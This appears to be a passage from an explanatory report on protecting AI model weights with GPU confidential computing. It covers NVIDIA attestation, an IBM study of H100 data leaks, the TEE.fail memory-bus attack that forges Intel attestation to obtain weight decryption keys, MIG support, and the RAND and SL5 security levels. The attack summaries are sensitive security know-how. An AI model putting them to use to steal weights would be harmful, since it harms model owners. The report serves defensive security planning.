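Attestation protects model weights only if their owner acts on the result. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), the driver blocks work on the GPU until it is marked as ready, but users can set that mark by hand. A careful owner would keep the weights encrypted and send the key only to a machine that had passed attestation. The check should also cover the virtual machine's software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup that combines NVIDIA's report on the GPU with a signed report about the virtual machine, produced by Intel's hardware.

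Confidential computing makes control of the host much less useful to an attacker. Someone who became root on the host through a container escape would find only encrypted weights. But the software inside the virtual machine can still read the weights, so a flaw in that software or in the driver there could expose them. Confidential mode removes most leaks between neighbours on a GPU, because each virtual machine gets at least one whole GPU. The mode also turns off performance counters and does not support MPS.

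The weights remain unencrypted inside the GPU's protected region. On the H100, the memory chips are in the same package as the processor. The blogger mohakchugh quotes NVIDIA as saying that such memory "is considered secure against everyday physical attack tools". The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell server card has memory outside the processor package and encrypts the traffic to that memory.

Models that need several GPUs have had weaker protection. On a Hopper server, one virtual machine can be assigned all eight GPUs, but the data they exchange over NVLink are not encrypted. Other tenants cannot reach those links, though someone who could physically tap them might read the traffic. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, and VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the encryption to a rack of 72 GPUs.

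### What the IBM study could and could not check

The IBM and Ohio State researchers examined NVIDIA's design from the position of an attacker who controls the host. They tested one H100 at a time because their system did not support confidential mode with several GPUs. NVIDIA has published little about how the design works, so the researchers modified the open-source parts of its driver to observe what passed between the virtual machine and the GPU.

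The researchers identified six routes for data. On the routes they could inspect, NVIDIA had encrypted the main contents but left some surrounding information exposed. A hostile host could follow the progress of some commands to the GPU and might be able to make the GPU repeat, reorder or skip them. The host could also see when the GPU was wiping memory and interfere with the signal that the wiping had finished. The time larger transfers took gave some indication of their size. None of this gave the researchers any weights, but a host that can interfere with commands is more dangerous than one that can only watch.

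Model weights normally reach the GPU through CUDA, so this route matters most for protecting them, but the researchers could not check it because the relevant parts of CUDA are closed source. They saw CUDA collect encryption keys and reasoned that it should encrypt the weights, but they call this speculation. An owner therefore has to trust NVIDIA that the weights are encrypted.

Researchers also tried to read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's main block of control registers. With confidential mode on, 1,042 still returned a nonzero value. That is a small share, and some of these registers are needed to manage the GPU, but NVIDIA has not published what they all do. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed information.

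Attestation can also fail on a GPU that nobody has tampered with. NVIDIA permanently switches off faulty memory channels in some Hopper GPUs, which changes the measurements in the attestation report. Drivers older than 550.127.05 do not recognise the change, so they reject the GPU. A driver update fixes this, but false alarms are a security problem because operators may learn to ignore failed checks.

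### TEE.fail and physical access

The IBM study assumed that the CPU's attestation could be trusted. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they placed a device between a server's memory and its motherboard to observe the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but theirs used second-hand parts and cost less than $1,000.

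Researchers used a weakness in Intel's memory encryption to work out a secret key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. With the key, they could sign false reports that a virtual machine was protected. They then presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, accepted this evidence while running without protection.

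Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. This is true of the overall guarantee but somewhat misleading about NVIDIA's part in it. The researchers exploited the GPU's dependence on the CPU and did not extract a key from a GPU or read its protected memory. Intel acknowledges this dependence when it says that a GPU alone is not a complete trusted environment.

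Model weights could still be stolen. If an owner's system automatically sends the decryption key to any machine that passes attestation, a dishonest data-centre operator could forge the attestation result and receive the key without attacking the GPU.

However, the attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, which rules out an ordinary cloud tenant or a remote hacker. The operator, a technician working with an administrator, or a government that seizes the building could still meet these conditions. Intel (2025) says that such physical attacks remain outside what its technology is meant to stop. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix.

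Intel told the researchers that an update could not change the memory encryption in its existing processors. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a secure location, or accepting only specific CPUs known to be in one. Both are sensible, but they require trusting the data centre, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Whether MIG works with confidential computing

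Giving every confidential virtual machine a whole GPU is expensive for small models. Combining MIG with confidential computing would let several tenants share a GPU, but NVIDIA has made conflicting public statements about this combination. Its MIG product page advertises Hopper and Blackwell instances isolated by confidential computing. Gu and colleagues, who found the memory-barrier leak between MIG instances, also saw the combination in an NVIDIA white paper, but there was no driver to test it with.

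NVIDIA's technical documents suggest otherwise. A reply in *MIG + Confidential Computing*, an undated thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, says the combination "is not currently supported". The user who asked had found that MIG stopped working once confidential mode was on. In *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, another user noticed that the newer white paper had dropped an earlier example with several tenants on one GPU. Nobody in that thread reported getting such a setup to work. Nertney and Mandakolathur list only modes that assign whole GPUs, and so do the August 2025 release notes. NVIDIA's later *Release Notes* for confidential containers add the B300, again with whole GPUs only.

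The combination therefore appears to be planned or possible in hardware but not available to customers. An owner who needs confidential computing should budget for whole GPUs. If NVIDIA releases a driver for it, someone will need to repeat the memory-barrier experiment, because encrypting data does not hide how long an operation takes.

### RAND's security levels and later standards

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND, is the best-known framework for protecting weights. According to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 report, it identifies 38 distinct attack methods and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It also defines five security levels. According to *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, a system at level 1 can withstand amateurs, one at level 3 can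 withstand criminal groups and insiders, and one at level 5 can withstand a state that has made the weights a top priority.

Level 5 has strict hardware requirements. RAND's proposals, as SecurityWeek reported, included completely isolated networks and chips that decrypt weights for use but never let the decrypted weights leave. RAND thought these measures could take five years to put in place. A completely isolated network would not host outside customers, so most attacks between tenants would no longer apply, but attacks by the owner's own staff and software would remain.

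*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn level 5 into detailed requirements. The first version, according to its front page, has 43 controls and aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. Today's GPU confidential computing would not be enough for level 5 by itself, because it relies on CPUs whose makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. University researchers have carried out such an attack for less than $1,000, and a state could probably do the same.

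Work on other standards is under way. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST, the American standards agency, includes talks on a RAND standard for level 3 and on a security framework for AI data centres. The European standards body ETSI has set requirements for AI computing platforms in general. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that they include giving each user as little access as possible, banning remote logins as root, and checking that nobody has altered the system's software. These are mostly ordinary security measures, but they would block thefts that are easier to carry out than any attack on GPU memory.

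AI companies have also studied confidential computing for their own models. A white paper on Anthropic's website describes two designs for running a model this way. One uses an accelerator with built-in support, and the other connects a protected CPU environment to the accelerator. The white paper sets out design principles but does not promise to run every model under them, which would be hard because large AI companies use several kinds of chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, notes that Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well as NVIDIA's GPUs, and that the TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Uneven protection matters because a thief needs only one copy of the weights and can choose the least protected.

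For a company that runs its own models on its own machines, weak GPU isolation is therefore a smaller risk than insiders and stolen credentials. The FAR.AI talk mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own computers, including laptops. An employee with access to such a copy, or an intruder with the employee's password, can take the whole model without touching a GPU. The company should first reduce the number of copies and the number of people who can read them, and limit how much data can leave its network. It should then patch drivers and container software, since a flaw in either can expose the host and every key on it.

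The order of priorities changes when a company puts its weights on somebody else's machines. The cloud provider's staff are then potential insiders whom the company did not hire and cannot supervise. Confidential computing is the main technical defence against them, and the company should want a whole GPU, attestation it checks itself, and evidence of where the server is. A company that lets outsiders run their own GPU programs beside its model also has reason to give GPU isolation a higher priority, because those outsiders already have the access that most published attacks require.
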